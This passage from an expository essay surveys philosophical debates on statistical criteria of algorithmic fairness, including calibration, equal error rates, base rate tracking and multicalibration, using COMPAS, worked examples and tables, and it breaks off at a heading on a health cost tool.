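Some philosophers would instead weaken calibration to a condition called Spanning, which requires only that each group's base rate lie between the lowest and highest scores in the group. Spanning is compatible with equal error rates. In the worked example, the court could give 0.7 to everyone the lottery flags and 0.2 to everyone else. Positives would then have the same average score in both groups, as would negatives, and both base rates would lie between 0.2 and 0.7. But only half of the people in group B with a score of 0.7 would be positives, so a judge could no longer read the score as a probability.

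Supporters of Spanning accept that it is weak and propose it only as one requirement among several. Even combined with equal error rates, it does not rule out useless scores. If a court tossed a coin to give each person a score of 0 or 1, the scores would come very close to meeting both conditions for large groups.

The theorem also takes base rates as given. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, study cases in which people decide whether to comply with a requirement, such as paying a tax, knowing that an algorithm will classify them. Let c be a person's cost of complying and r the benefit of a favourable decision. Let T be the chance of a favourable decision for people who comply and F the chance for those who do not. A person complies if

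**c ≤ r × (T − F).**

An institution can therefore give every group the same T and F, then adjust r until every group complies at the same rate. The base rates are then equal, so equal error rates and equal predictive values no longer conflict.

The drawback is that the same decision may need to have different consequences for different groups. In one of Penn and Patty's examples, 50% of one group and 16% of another would comply without any incentive, because compliance is more burdensome for the second group. To bring both to 50%, the institution must reward favourable decisions in the second group and attach no benefit to them in the first. In another example, equal rewards raise compliance to 84% in both groups. In a third, equal consequences are possible only if the institution penalises compliance, which then falls from 50% in one group and 84% in the other to 16% in both.

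These are mathematical examples, not estimates for any real institution. The approach also works only for behaviour that people can still change. It could apply to next year's tax return, but not to a defendant's past convictions.

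## Is calibration the one statistical criterion that fairness requires?

Whether fairness requires calibration or equal error rates matters to a court that has to choose between them. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden argues that ten of the eleven criteria he considers are not necessary for fairness, and that only calibration within groups might be. He considers only whether an algorithm is unfair to individuals because of the group they belong to, not other ways it might treat them unfairly.

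### Coins and rooms

Hedden describes a predictor that seems obviously fair and then checks which criteria it violates. Each person gets a biased coin at random, labeled with its chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. The predictor uses the number on the label as the person's risk score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. No other method can be expected to do as well, and the prediction doesn't depend on which room the person is in.

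Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as labelled, 10 of the 20 people in each room are positives. The base rates are equal, so the impossibility theorem does not apply.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of positives | 0.69 | 0.52 |
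| Average score of negatives | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Of those predicted tails, share who get tails | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| Number predicted heads divided by number who get heads | 1.2 | 1 |

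Each row gives a value that one criterion requires to be equal in the two rooms, and the values differ in every row. Calibration is the only criterion that holds. The gaps arise because most coins in room A are easy to predict, while every coin in room B has a chance of heads close to 0.5. Hedden concludes that nobody has a complaint based on their room, even if the predictions lead to prizes or penalties. If so, none of the ten violated criteria is necessary for fairness, because a fair predictor can violate all of them.

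Hedden qualifies this conclusion. Race, unlike a room, is a basis of historical oppression and influences people's traits and behaviour. A gap in error rates may still be evidence of unfairness, such as reliance on a proxy for race. He also thinks calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness, since fairness may restrict what information an algorithm uses.

He gives the usual positive argument for calibration, that a given score should be the same evidence about people in every group. Elzayn and Goldin add that without calibration, a decision maker who knew people's groups would have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently.

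### Are people like coins?

In *People are not coins* (2022), Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues object that a coin's label describes that coin itself. Someone could find the coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times. A court can't repeatedly release the same defendant to measure her risk, so COMPAS has to estimate it from the records of people who resemble her.

They compare two ways of pricing car insurance. One uses only the customer's own driving record, while the other uses the accident records of drivers of similar age and sex. The second method charges the customer for what other people did, which they think conflicts with a right to be treated as an individual. Other considerations can outweigh this right. For example, an emergency doctor should use group statistics if doing so improves the patient's chance of survival. But if predictions based on other people need a justification,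 it may have to include a fair distribution of the harm from mistakes, and equal error rates might be part of that.

Fairness may still require equal error rates, but this gives no argument that it does. Hedden also gives a more general version of his case, in which any calibrated algorithm predicts reoffending or loan default and the people it scores are sent to two rooms at random. The ten criteria can fail here too, but the algorithm is not unfair to anyone because of their room. The algorithm could have learned from other people's records, so using such data is not enough to make unequal error rates unfair.

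A defender of equal error rates could reply that the criterion applies only to groups, such as races, whose members already face disadvantage. Hedden's rooms example cannot refute that narrower claim, but the defender would still need to argue for it separately.

### Do we expect calibration in hiring?

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts that even calibration is necessary for fairness. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. Past discrimination has kept women from getting experience, so 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women are. The hiring committee ignores sex and correctly judges 90% of qualified applicants and 90% of unqualified applicants.

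| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants whom the committee judges qualified | 162 of 180 | 18 of 20 |
| Unqualified applicants whom the committee judges qualified | 32 of 320 | 48 of 480 |
| Of those judged qualified, share who are | 162/194 = 84% | 18/66 = 27% |

An experiment with identical applications under male and female names would find no bias here, and Lippert-Rasmussen thinks most people would agree with that result. Yet the committee's approval is much stronger evidence that a man is qualified than that a woman is. If this difference wronged men, they could still have a complaint after the firm gave every man five extra points for being male, as long as some of the difference remained. That seems absurd, because the firm would then be favouring them.

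Lippert-Rasmussen finds no relevant difference between hiring and sentencing. He argues that it should not matter whether a person or a machine makes the decision, whether it confers a benefit or a harm, or whether the state makes it. He concludes that calibration is not necessary in court either. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a later version of the argument, restricts the claim to miscalibration that results from different base rates.

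In the hiring case, Lippert-Rasmussen calls equal positive predictive value "calibration". Hedden rejects that criterion too, and his coin predictor violates it. The case is therefore a better objection to Northpointe's defence of COMPAS than to Hedden's view.

The example can, however, be turned into a case about scores. Of the 260 applicants whom the committee judges qualified, 180 (69%) actually are. If the firm gives all 260 a score of 0.69, the score is too low for the men and far too high for the women. With no other evidence about the applicants, the firm could calibrate the scores for each sex only by treating sex as evidence of ability, which many people would find more objectionable than the miscalibration.

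Hedden discusses a similar conflict using coins without labels. If a predictor knows only that the coins in room A have a 0.1 chance of heads and those in room B a 0.3 chance, it has to take the room into account to be calibrated. He would be inclined to give up blindness to group membership rather than calibration. That choice is easy to accept for rooms, but much harder to accept for women who lack experience because of discrimination. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022), by Loi and Heitz, argues that miscalibration is unfair in some contexts and not in others, so an example from one context does not settle the question for the others.

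Castro rejects calibration as a requirement for a different reason. He imagines a tool, SEXTANT, that corrects for police bias in arrest records. Suppose that, in each racial group, 20% of the people who score 0.2 commit a new offence, but the police arrest all the Black offenders and only half of the white ones. The rearrest rates at that score are 20% for Black people and 10% for white people, so SEXTANT fails calibration as it is usually measured, against rearrests. Calling the tool unfair for that reason would be odd. But SEXTANT is calibrated to offences, so the example shows only that fairness does not require calibration to a biased record.

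### Base rate tracking

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, defends a rival criterion that he first proposed in 2022. Base rate tracking requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates:

**average score in A − average score in B = p_A − p_B**

Under Eva's criterion, an algorithm should treat groups differently only to the extent that they differ in the relevant respect. He relates this to the individual fairness condition of Dwork and colleagues, but his criterion compares groups, using their base rates instead of a disputed measure of how similar two people are.

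Every calibrated score satisfies base rate tracking, because its average in each group equals that group's base rate. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) shows that the reverse is not true, using two groups whose base rates are 2/3 and 1/3. If everyone in the first group scores 5/6 and everyone in the second scores 1/2, the averages differ by 1/3, as the base rates do, but every score is 1/6 too high.

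Eva argues against requiring calibration with the example of an algorithm that predicts drivers' accidents from their credit records alone. The four groups below are the same size.

| Drivers | Score | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 5% | 3.75% |
| Young, bad credit | 10% | 3.75% |
| Old, good credit | 5% | 2.5% |
| Old, bad credit | 10% | 5% |

Young and old drivers have the same average score, 7.5%, and the same average risk, 3.75%, so base rate tracking holds. Calibration fails because a score of 5% goes with a lower risk for old drivers than for young ones, while at a score of 10%, old drivers have the higher risk. Eva considers the algorithm fair to both age groups because these errors offset each other.

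Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, finds this unpersuasive. The algorithm underestimates the risk of old drivers with bad credit, but that does little to compensate old drivers with good credit. It also divides young drivers by credit record, although credit is unrelated to young drivers' risk.

Her criticism points to a general weakness of criteria based only on averages. In the earlier worked example, group B has 20 people with a risk of 0.7 and 80 with a risk of 0.2, so its base rate is 30%. A scorer could give the 20 riskiest people a score of 0 and everyone else 0.375. The group's average score would still be 0.3, so base rate tracking would allow these scores even though they rank the riskiest people lowest. Base rate tracking can therefore be at most one requirement among several.

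Replacing calibration with base rate tracking also does not avoid the conflict with equal error rates. If x and y are again the average scores of a group's negatives and positives, the group's average score exceeds its base rate p by

**x − p(x + 1 − y).**

Base rate tracking requires this amount to be the same in both groups. If x and y are also the same in both groups, then p must be too, unless x + 1 − y is zero, which happens only with perfect prediction. Stewart and colleagues prove the same result for a version of the criterion that compares ratios instead of differences.

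### Calibration is not enough

A scorer can satisfy calibration by discarding information. Stewart (2022), in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*, points out that scores are calibrated if everyone receives their group's base rate. In the worked example, suppose the scorer ignores all differences among the 100 people in group B and gives each of them a score of 0.3, while people in group A keep their detailed scores of 0.7 and 0.2. Group B's scores are still calibrated, because 30 of the 100 are positives.

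Suppose the court detains everyone who scores above 0.25, which is the least harmful threshold if a wrongful release is three times as bad as a wrongful detention.

| Group B | Detailed scores | Everyone scores 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People detained | 20 | 100 |
| People detained whose known risk was 0.2 | 0 | 80 |
| Negatives detained | 6 | 70 |
| Positives released | 16 | 0 |

The 40 people in group A with a risk of 0.2 go home, while the 80 people in group B with the same risk go to jail. Yet the score is calibrated in both groups, and the court uses one threshold for everyone. The court cannot justify the result as caution, because discarding the information raises the total harm in group B from 54 to 70 if a wrongful detention counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrongful release as 3.

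The same arithmetic applies to redlining, in which US lenders refused mortgages across whole neighbourhoods, many of them Black, regardless of applicants' own finances. Suppose the 100 people in group B are applicants from one neighbourhood, and a positive is someone who would default. A lender that assigns each of them the neighbourhood's average risk, and refuses anyone above 25%, will turn away all 100, including 80 whom it could have identified as safe enough for a loan. Its scores could still be perfectly calibrated, and it could truthfully say that it held every neighbourhood to the same standard.

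Discarding information can also help a group. At a threshold of 0.5, the court would release everyone in group B, including the 20 people with a risk of 0.7.

A defender of calibration could reply that the uniform score is less accurate, and that fairness also requires decision makers to use the relevant information they have. That is plausible, but it adds a second requirement beyond calibration. Calibration alone cannot distinguish a lender that ignored applicants' finances from one that had no way of learning about them, although the 80 safer applicants have a much stronger complaint against the first lender.

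Castro gives another example of a score that is calibrated but unfair. ASTROLABE, an imaginary tool, is calibrated to rearrests in a place where the police arrest Black people more often than others for the same conduct, so it overestimates how often Black people offend. Here the problem is the target variable, and using more of the available information might only make the tool better at predicting biased arrests.

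### One person belongs to many groups

People often explain calibration by saying that a score "means the same thing" for people in every group. Hu argues that calibration cannot guarantee this, because everyone belongs to many groups. In her example, an algorithm gives people in eight equal-sized groups a score of 8 out of 10. The table shows the share of positives in each group.

| | Black | White |
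|---|---|---|
| Men aged 35 | 80% | 100% |
| Men aged 20 | 100% | 90% |
| Women aged 35 | 80% | 60% |
| Women aged 20 | 60% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race, because 80% of the Black people and 80% of the white people are positives. It is also calibrated by age, but not by sex, because 92.5% of the men and 67.5% of the women are positives.

Emily, a white woman aged 20, has a score of 8. Her risk is 80% if we think of her as a white person, 67.5% as a woman, and 70% if we consider her race, sex and age together. Philosophers call this choice of group the reference class problem. Hu argues that we can use calibration by race to interpret Emily's score only if race is the right group to use for her. If we knew the right group for each person, we could look up their risk directly and would not need calibration to interpret their scores.

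One reply is that calibration concerns people on average. A white person and a Black person picked at random from those who score 8 are equally likely to be positives. Hu thinks this has much less moral weight, because nothing follows from it about how to treat an actual person.

Even this average guarantee can fail when a judge learns more about a defendant. Among the women who score 8, 70% of the Black women and 65% of the white women are positives. A judge who knows a defendant's sex therefore has a reason to consider her race too, even though the score is calibrated by race. Hu's objection undermines the usual explanation of why fairness would require calibration but not the other criteria, though she allows that calibration may still help to uncover other kinds of unfairness.

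Requiring calibration for every possible group would be too demanding, because Stewart proves that only a perfect score can achieve it. If someone has a score of 0.8, the group containing only that person has a positive rate of either 0% or 100%, not 80%. Allowing a small tolerance doesn't help much. If a score has to be within 5 percentage points of the actual rate in every group, it has to be at least 95% for every person who is positive and at most 5% for everyone else.

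A shorter list of groups can miss people who belong to two of them. Stewart gives an example in which six people have a score of 2/3:

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 1 positive, 1 negative | 1 positive |
| Women | 1 positive | 1 positive, 1 negative |

Two thirds of the men are positives, and so are two thirds of the women, the Black people and the white people. The score is calibrated by race and by sex, but it is too low for the only Black woman, who is a positive. If a positive is someone who would do a job well, an employer who relies on the score will underrate her.

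Stewart connects this to a lawsuit that the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw used to introduce the idea of intersectionality. Five Black women sued General Motors, which had hired no Black women before 1964 and later laid people off by seniority. The court would not let them sue as Black women, and it found no sex discrimination because the company had hired other women before 1964.

A score calibrated for each combination of race and sex is also calibrated for each race and each sex, so checking the combinations is safer. But these groups are smaller, and in some populations only a perfect score is calibrated for all of them.

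### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2018 called multicalibration. It requires a score to be approximately calibrated in every group on a long list, including groups that overlap. A simple version of the method has three steps:

1. Look for a group on the list in which people with the same score have an actual rate that differs from the score by more than a set tolerance.
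2. Change those people's score to the actual rate.
3. Repeat until no such group is left.

In Hu's example, everyone starts with a score equivalent to 0.8. The first corrections raise the men to 0.925 and lower the women to 0.675. This disturbs calibration by race, because the actual rates are 90% for Black men and 95% for white men, and 70% for Black women and 65% for white women. Each rate differs from the score by 2.5 percentage points, as do the corresponding rates by age. If the list contains only the groups for race, sex and age, the method stops here with a tolerance of 3 points but would continue with a tolerance of 2.

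Changing the scores of a share w of the population by t, to match that group's actual rate, lowers the mean squared error by w × t². If w and t never fall below some positive minimum, each correction lowers the error by at least a fixed amount, so the corrections must eventually stop because the error cannot fall below zero. Multicalibration therefore makes the score more accurate on the data used for the corrections.

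It can also detect the problem in the redlining example. If the list includes the 80 safer people in group B, their score of 0.3 fails because only 20% of them are positives. The method would lower their score to 0.2, and a court with a threshold of 0.25 would release them.

Multicalibration requires enough people in each group to estimate the actual rate, and data on who belongs to which group. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti et al., 2025) reports, from experiments on real data, that a model can come close to multicalibration using proxies when data on sensitive groups are incomplete or missing. Multicalibration does not remove the conflict with equal error rates, because a score must still be approximately calibrated by race if racial groups are among the groups covered.

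*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) presents multicalibration as a way to keep a model consistent with evidence from many reference classes at once. Hu replies to this kind of work that adding groups may make predictions more accurate but does not ensure that two people's scores mean the same thing unless the groups include the right one for each person.

Someone also has to decide which groups go on the list. Eva would include those that matter for social and historical reasons, but which groups matter can change. Stewart illustrates this with the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people with size 8 feet have little in common until shoes in that size become very hard to find.

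## Do unequal error rates wrong anyone?

Even if fairness requires calibration, it may also require something else. In the worked example, the score is calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, but the false positive rate is about four times as high in group A as in group B. A woman wrongly detained in group A can object that the court jailed her needlessly, but so can anyone wrongly detained in group B. To object to the unequal rates, she has to show that the gap itself wrongs her.

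On the evidence the court had, the chance that her detention was a mistake was 30%, the same as for anyone with her score in either group. The argument that she ran a greater risk than someone like her in group B holds only if we take as given that she would not have been arrested again, which nobody knew at the time.

### The case against the complaint

In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) argues that only the risk given the available evidence matters. He imagines a fairly reliable teacher who grades papers from two sections of a course.

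| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs the teacher gives | 10, including 2 mistakes | 20, including 4 mistakes |
| Share of A papers that get a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in Section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as an equally good student in Section 1. Long answers that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the teacher would have graded his paper the same way there. Long argues more generally that a higher false positive rate does not give people a reason to wish they belonged to another group. Without such a reason, they have no complaint based on the gap in error rates, and if nobody has such a complaint, the gap is not unfair to anyone.

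He strengthens the point by supposing that the teacher grades Section 1 slightly more harshly and gives it 12 Bs, three of them by mistake. Filbert should then be glad to be in Section 2, even though the rate there is still much higher than in Section 1, where it rises to only 15%.

The example assumes that the teacher grades both sections by the same standard, but its numbers do not guarantee this. Of the teacher's As, 18 out of 20 are right in Section 1 but only 6 out of 10 in Section 2. A single standard could produce both results if the papers in Section 2 were harder to judge. But if the A papers in Section 2 were as clearly good as those in Section 1, the teacher would have to be grading Section 2 more harshly, and Filbert would have good reason to wish he were in Section 1.

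Long's first premise is also less secure for race than for sections of a course. Filbert's paper would be the same in either section, but a Black defendant might have had fewer arrests on her record if she had been white. In cases like hers, a person's group affects the evidence itself. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) identifies such cases as a problem for a simple principle of equal protection from mistakes and proposes a causal version instead. Long could answer, perhaps correctly, that the defendant's complaint is then about the police and not about error rates, but she would still have a complaint.

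### Clear cases and close calls

One standard can produce such different error rates when one group's cases are harder to judge. Suppose a tax office reviews 100 unusual returns from employees and 100 from self-employed people. In each group, 50 returns understate the person's income, and these are the positives. Employers report what they pay, so most employees' returns are clearly right or clearly wrong. Returns from self-employed people are harder to judge. The office audits every return with a risk score above 0.5.

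| Risk score | Employees | Self-employed people | Audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 10 | No |
| 0.4 | 10 | 40 | No |
| 0.6 | 10 | 40 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 40 | 10 | Yes |
| Honest returns that the office audits | 8 of 50 (16%) | 17 of 50 (34%) | |

An honest self-employed person is about twice as likely to face an audit as an honest employee, even though the two groups have equal base rates and the office treats any two people with the same risk alike. Only the office's treatment of people near the threshold reveals its standard, but an error rate also averages in people far from the threshold. A group with many clear cases will therefore have low error rates under almost any standard. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality.

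Now suppose the office becomes biased against employees and starts auditing their returns at a score of 0.4. It then audits 14 of the 50 honest employees, a false positive rate of 28%. That is still lower than the 34% rate for self-employed people, even though employees face the harsher standard. Comparing false positive rates can therefore miss open discrimination and suggest discrimination where there is none.

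Long thinks that equal false positive rates seem fair because we confuse cases where we know who qualifies with cases where we don't. Suppose the organisers of a caving trip know that 150 people are short enough to go, but they have room for only 120. A fair lottery would give each of the 150, man or woman, a one in five chance of missing out. A court can't hold a lottery among the people who would stay out of trouble, because it doesn't know who they are. It can equalise their chances of a false positive across groups only by treating people with the same risk differently.

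This explains why the court cannot give every negative the same chance, but not why the group rates would be morally irrelevant. A court may know those rates even when it cannot identify a single negative. Long's argument is strongest as an objection to inferring from a gap in false positive rates that one group faced a harsher standard.

### How bad is each kind of mistake?

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, looks at the balance between false positives and false negatives. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should find John liable in a civil suit but acquit him in a criminal trial. Criminal law treats convicting an innocent person as much worse than acquitting a guilty one. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In a civil suit, the two mistakes are about equally bad.

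We can describe a legal standard either by the confidence it requires or by the ratio of mistakes it accepts. If juries needed proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict white defendants, but convicted Black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not, that would plainly be discrimination. Hellman argues that accepting a different ratio of mistakes for each group would be discrimination too. In ProPublica's data, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants, but about half the false negative rate for white defendants. It looks as if someone had worried mainly about releasing dangerous people when defendants were Black, and about jailing harmless people when they were white.

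Hellman's ratio works better than the false positive rate in the tax example. With one threshold, the false positive and false negative rates are equal within each group, at 16% for employees and 34% for self-employed people, so the ratio is 1 for both groups. When the office lowers the threshold for employees, their false negative rate falls to 8% and their ratio rises to 3.5, correctly showing that the office has become harsher on them.

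It works here because the base rates are equal. In groups A and B, whose base rates differ, the ratios are 2.3 and 0.16 even though the court uses one threshold. Hellman accepts this limitation, citing *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). She points out that if the police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, the ratio of mistakes would be very different from the ratio among people they had good reason to suspect. Blackstone's ratio is meant for people against whom the evidence is equally strong, while error rates cover everyone.

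She therefore concludes that unequal ratios are a reason to suspect unfairness, but are not unfair in themselves. Officials who find them have reason to check the data for bias and to consider whether the decision adds to an earlier injustice. She thinks the most promising remedy is a more accurate model, which may need to use race. For example, unstable housing might predict reoffending better for white people than for Black people, and a model that used race could then give it less weight for Black people.

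Hellman also argues that equal predictive value concerns what we should believe about people, not how we should treat them. Long's discussion of calibration suggests, in reply, that once a court acts on a score, a difference in what the score means leads to a difference in treatment. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80% risk for white defendants but a 60% risk for Black defendants, and a judge who doesn't know this detains everyone who scores 8. The result is the same as if the judge had accurate scores and deliberately set a lower threshold for detaining Black defendants.

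In *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, Babic and Johnson King (2023) offer a deeper reason to care about the balance of mistakes. They hold that fairness depends on how much a decision maker cares about people in different groups, not on the groups' outcomes. They draw on the philosopher P. F. Strawson's idea that we resent people who fail to show us goodwill. Unequal care leads to unequal thresholds. Suppose a court thinks a wrongful detention is three times as bad as a wrongful release in group B, but only equally bad in group A. By the earlier formula, its threshold is 0.75 for B and 0.5 for A. A defendant in A who scores 0.7 will be jailed, and she has good reason to resent it because the court would have released her if she were in B.

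According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King treat a difference in the ratio of mistakes as evidence of unequal care, though other facts may outweigh it. This brings them closer to Long, who also thinks the unfairness lies in unjustified thresholds. Equal care does not always require equal thresholds. Long sees many reasons to believe that pretrial detention does more harm to Black defendants and their communities. If it does, that greater harm, rather than the gap in error rates, might give a court that cared equally about everyone reason to demand stronger evidence before detaining Black defendants.

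### When the evidence is worse for one group

A decision maker can use the right thresholds and still show too little care, for example by never trying to learn more about people in one group. The philosopher David Gray Grant uses the term "evidentiary unfairness" for cases where people who are good risks have trouble showing it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, disadvantaged people often have fewer of the traits that predict good outcomes. Living in a poor neighbourhood predicts both reoffending and default, so a poor person who would repay a loan may have no way to show that she differs from her neighbours.

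Unlike Long's argument, this explains why it matters what the person would actually do. Of two equally reliable borrowers, one may get a loan only because her life has produced better evidence of her reliability. The strongest reply is that the lender did not create this difference and has to act on the evidence it has. Equalising error rates would not give the other borrower better evidence, and in the worked example it meant jailing more people who would have stayed out of trouble. This is a strong objection to equalising error rates, but a complaint can be sound even if its most obvious remedy is bad.

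Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, hold that a model is just only if nobody could make it work better for systematically disadvantaged groups without making it disproportionately worse for advantaged ones. One of their examples is exam-monitoring software that performs worse for students with darker skin, partly because cameras are designed with lighter skin as the norm. They argue that the injustice is worse if the reason for the poor performance is objectionable, or if the organisation that endorses the model is powerful.

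Their principle does not condemn every gap in error rates. They regard infra-marginality as an innocent statistical artefact that makes a gap less serious, and they say the same of Hedden's coins, where nothing is at stake and neither room has a history of injustice. In the tax example, the principle would apply only if self-employed people were systematically disadvantaged. It would then matter whether the office could easily resolve the close calls, perhaps by asking for bank records.

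The principle is hard to apply without saying what counts as a disproportionate loss or which kind of performance matters. In the worked example, the court is almost equally accurate for the two groups, although their false positive rates differ widely. It is also unclear when infra-marginality is morally unobjectionable. A group may have many close calls because schools, employers or the police have treated its members badly, and Lazar and Stone say that past injustice makes poor performance worse. But their focus on what someone could have done gives a defendant a more definite complaint than the gap in error rates alone does. She can object that the court could have obtained better evidence about people like her but did not.

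### What would justify the difference?

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, object that Long and Hedden show only that unequal error rates can be fair between groups with no social significance, and that it does not follow that such rates can be fair between races or religions. They adapt Long's example to a grader whose students are Buddhist or Muslim.

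| | Buddhist students | Muslim students |
|---|---|---|
| Students who get an A | 3, of whom 2 deserve it | 300, of whom 200 deserve it |
| Students who get a B | 300, of whom 200 deserve it | 3, of whom 2 deserve it |
| Students who deserve an A and get one | 2 of 102 (2%) | 200 of 201 (99.5%) |

Every grade is right two thirds of the time in both groups, but an excellent Buddhist student almost never gets an A. Long could reply that this grader is bad at the job. The grades follow religion so closely that the grader might hardly have read the papers, and Long accepts that people may object to a procedure that exposes them to more mistakes than necessary. This reply works if a better way of grading is available. If not, Long has to say that the 100 excellent Buddhist students who got a B have no complaint about how their group fared, which is hard to accept.

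Loi and colleagues think that neither equal error rates nor equal predictive values are always required. To find the right criterion, we have to answer two questions about the case:

- What justifies giving some people better outcomes than others? It might be need, effort or the quality of their work.
- What do people gain or lose from the procedure?

If a benefit is equally justified for two people, a fair procedure gives them the same chance of receiving it, whichever socially important groups they belong to. For example, if a paper's quality justifies its grade, and the grade is what benefits the student, then equally good papers must have the same chance of an A in every group, as equal error rates require.

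Other answers lead to equal predictive values. If everyone a university admits has an equal claim to benefit, and the benefit is graduating, then the same share of admitted students should graduate in each group. Loi and colleagues accept that their principle may support neither criterion in many real cases.

When the principle is applied to detention, the two sides disagree about who has an equal claim to freedom. If only what a person would actually do can justify jailing her, everyone who would stay out of trouble has an equal claim, and the gap between groups A and B is unfair. If a high risk on the available evidence is enough, people with the same score have equal claims, and the court has treated them alike. The second view fits better with what a court can know, but the first explains why a wrongly detained person still seems to have a grievance after everyone has followed the rules.

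### Detention or an offer of help

The same error rates can support a different complaint when the people flagged receive help. Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* discusses Castro's example of officials who give free anger management counselling to defendants at high risk of violence. Men have a higher false positive rate than women, but few people would call the policy unfair to men.

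Such uses are realistic. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a system, built with Allegheny County's Department of Human Services, that helps officials reach people who may need rental assistance. *Bias In, Bias Out* (Mayson, 2019) argues that the criminal justice system should respond to risk with support instead of restraint wherever possible.

If Broward County had used COMPAS to offer support, the complaint would have come mainly from white defendants, because their false negative rate was higher. Long points out that equalising false positive rates for such a benefit would require raising the threshold for Black defendants, so fewer of them would get help. Someone who thinks unequal error rates are always unfair has to take the white defendants' complaint as seriously as the original one. Lazar and Stone do not have to, because their principle protects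 only systematically disadvantaged groups.

The consequences of a mistake can also make a failure of calibration harmless. In another of Fleisher's examples, a city gives every house the highest risk score for lead paint because treating a house is cheap and missing one could poison a child. Black and white homeowners' houses are not equally likely to contain lead, so the same score corresponds to a different probability of lead for each group, but nobody has a reason to object.

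*Utility on the brain* (Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald, 2025) found that people chose different fairness criteria when given a framework for thinking about benefits and harms. This suggests that people's choices depend on how they think about consequences, but it does not show which criterion is right.

Long notes that each needless detention may do more damage in a community that already has many, which could justify a higher threshold for detaining people from that group. But this harm depends on how many people in the community are wrongly detained, which the false positive rate does not measure. If the Broward court had detained everyone with a medium or high score, it would have wrongly detained 22% of all Black defendants and 14% of all white defendants, a much smaller gap than the one between their false positive rates.

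### Comparing matched people

The philosopher Fabian Beigang proposes comparing only people who are alike in every respect except the protected trait. If we assume that people with the same score are alike in every way that matters, the worked example shows how this could help. We can match 20 people who score 0.7 and 40 who score 0.2 in group A with the same numbers in group B. Each matched group has 22 positives and 38 negatives. In each group, the court detains 6 of the negatives (16%) and releases 8 of the positives (36%). The positive predictive value is 70% in both groups, so the conflict between the criteria disappears. The original gap arose because group A had more high scorers, not because the court treated similar people differently.

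Matching people on the traits a model uses may hide a problem with those traits. Beigang describes an algorithm that is biased against young people and has a higher false positive rate for one ethnic group only because more of its members are young. He considers the algorithm fair to the ethnic group. Loi and colleagues disagree, because the group's members still do worse, whatever the cause.

The method also assumes that we can separate race from the traits associated with it, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny. Fleisher adds that the method relies on idealised assumptions that real cases often don't meet. A matched comparison can thus show that a model treats similar people alike, but someone still has to decide which differences between people should count.

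### Unfairness itself, or evidence of it?

Grant treats a version of equal error rates as a requirement of fairness. Loi and colleagues do so only when the algorithm predicts the same facts that justify unequal outcomes. Lazar and Stone think the injustice lies in failing to improve a model that works badly for a disadvantaged group, so a gap that nobody could reasonably reduce need not be unjust.

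Hellman treats unequal ratios of mistakes as evidence of unfairness, as do Babic and Johnson King. Fleisher extends this view to all the statistical criteria, and holds that the strength of the evidence a violation provides depends on what else we know about the case. Even Long, who denies that unequal false positive rates are unfair, says they are often a symptom of some other unfairness and a reason to look more closely at the decision.

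The disagreement matters in practice after the court has been investigated. Suppose the investigation finds that the court's records are accurate, its threshold is right for both groups, and no better evidence was available. If unequal error rates are only evidence of unfairness, the wrongly detained woman in group A can still object to her detention, but not to how the court treated her group. If unequal error rates are unfair in themselves, she can object to both, even though nobody at the court could have done better with the evidence they had.

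## Can a model be accurate about the wrong thing?

Calibration, equal error rates and equal positive predictive value all compare scores or decisions with recorded outcomes. These outcomes often stand in for something else, such as arrests for crime in court records or bills for illness in hospital records. If the record is wrong by different amounts for different groups, a model trained on it learns the error, and a test that uses the same record cannot detect it. Researchers call this label bias, because a "label" is the recorded outcome in each training case. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) cites Jacobs and Wallach's argument that many fairness failures come from a mismatch between a concept, such as "risk" or "merit", and the data used to represent it.

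### A health tool that predicted cost

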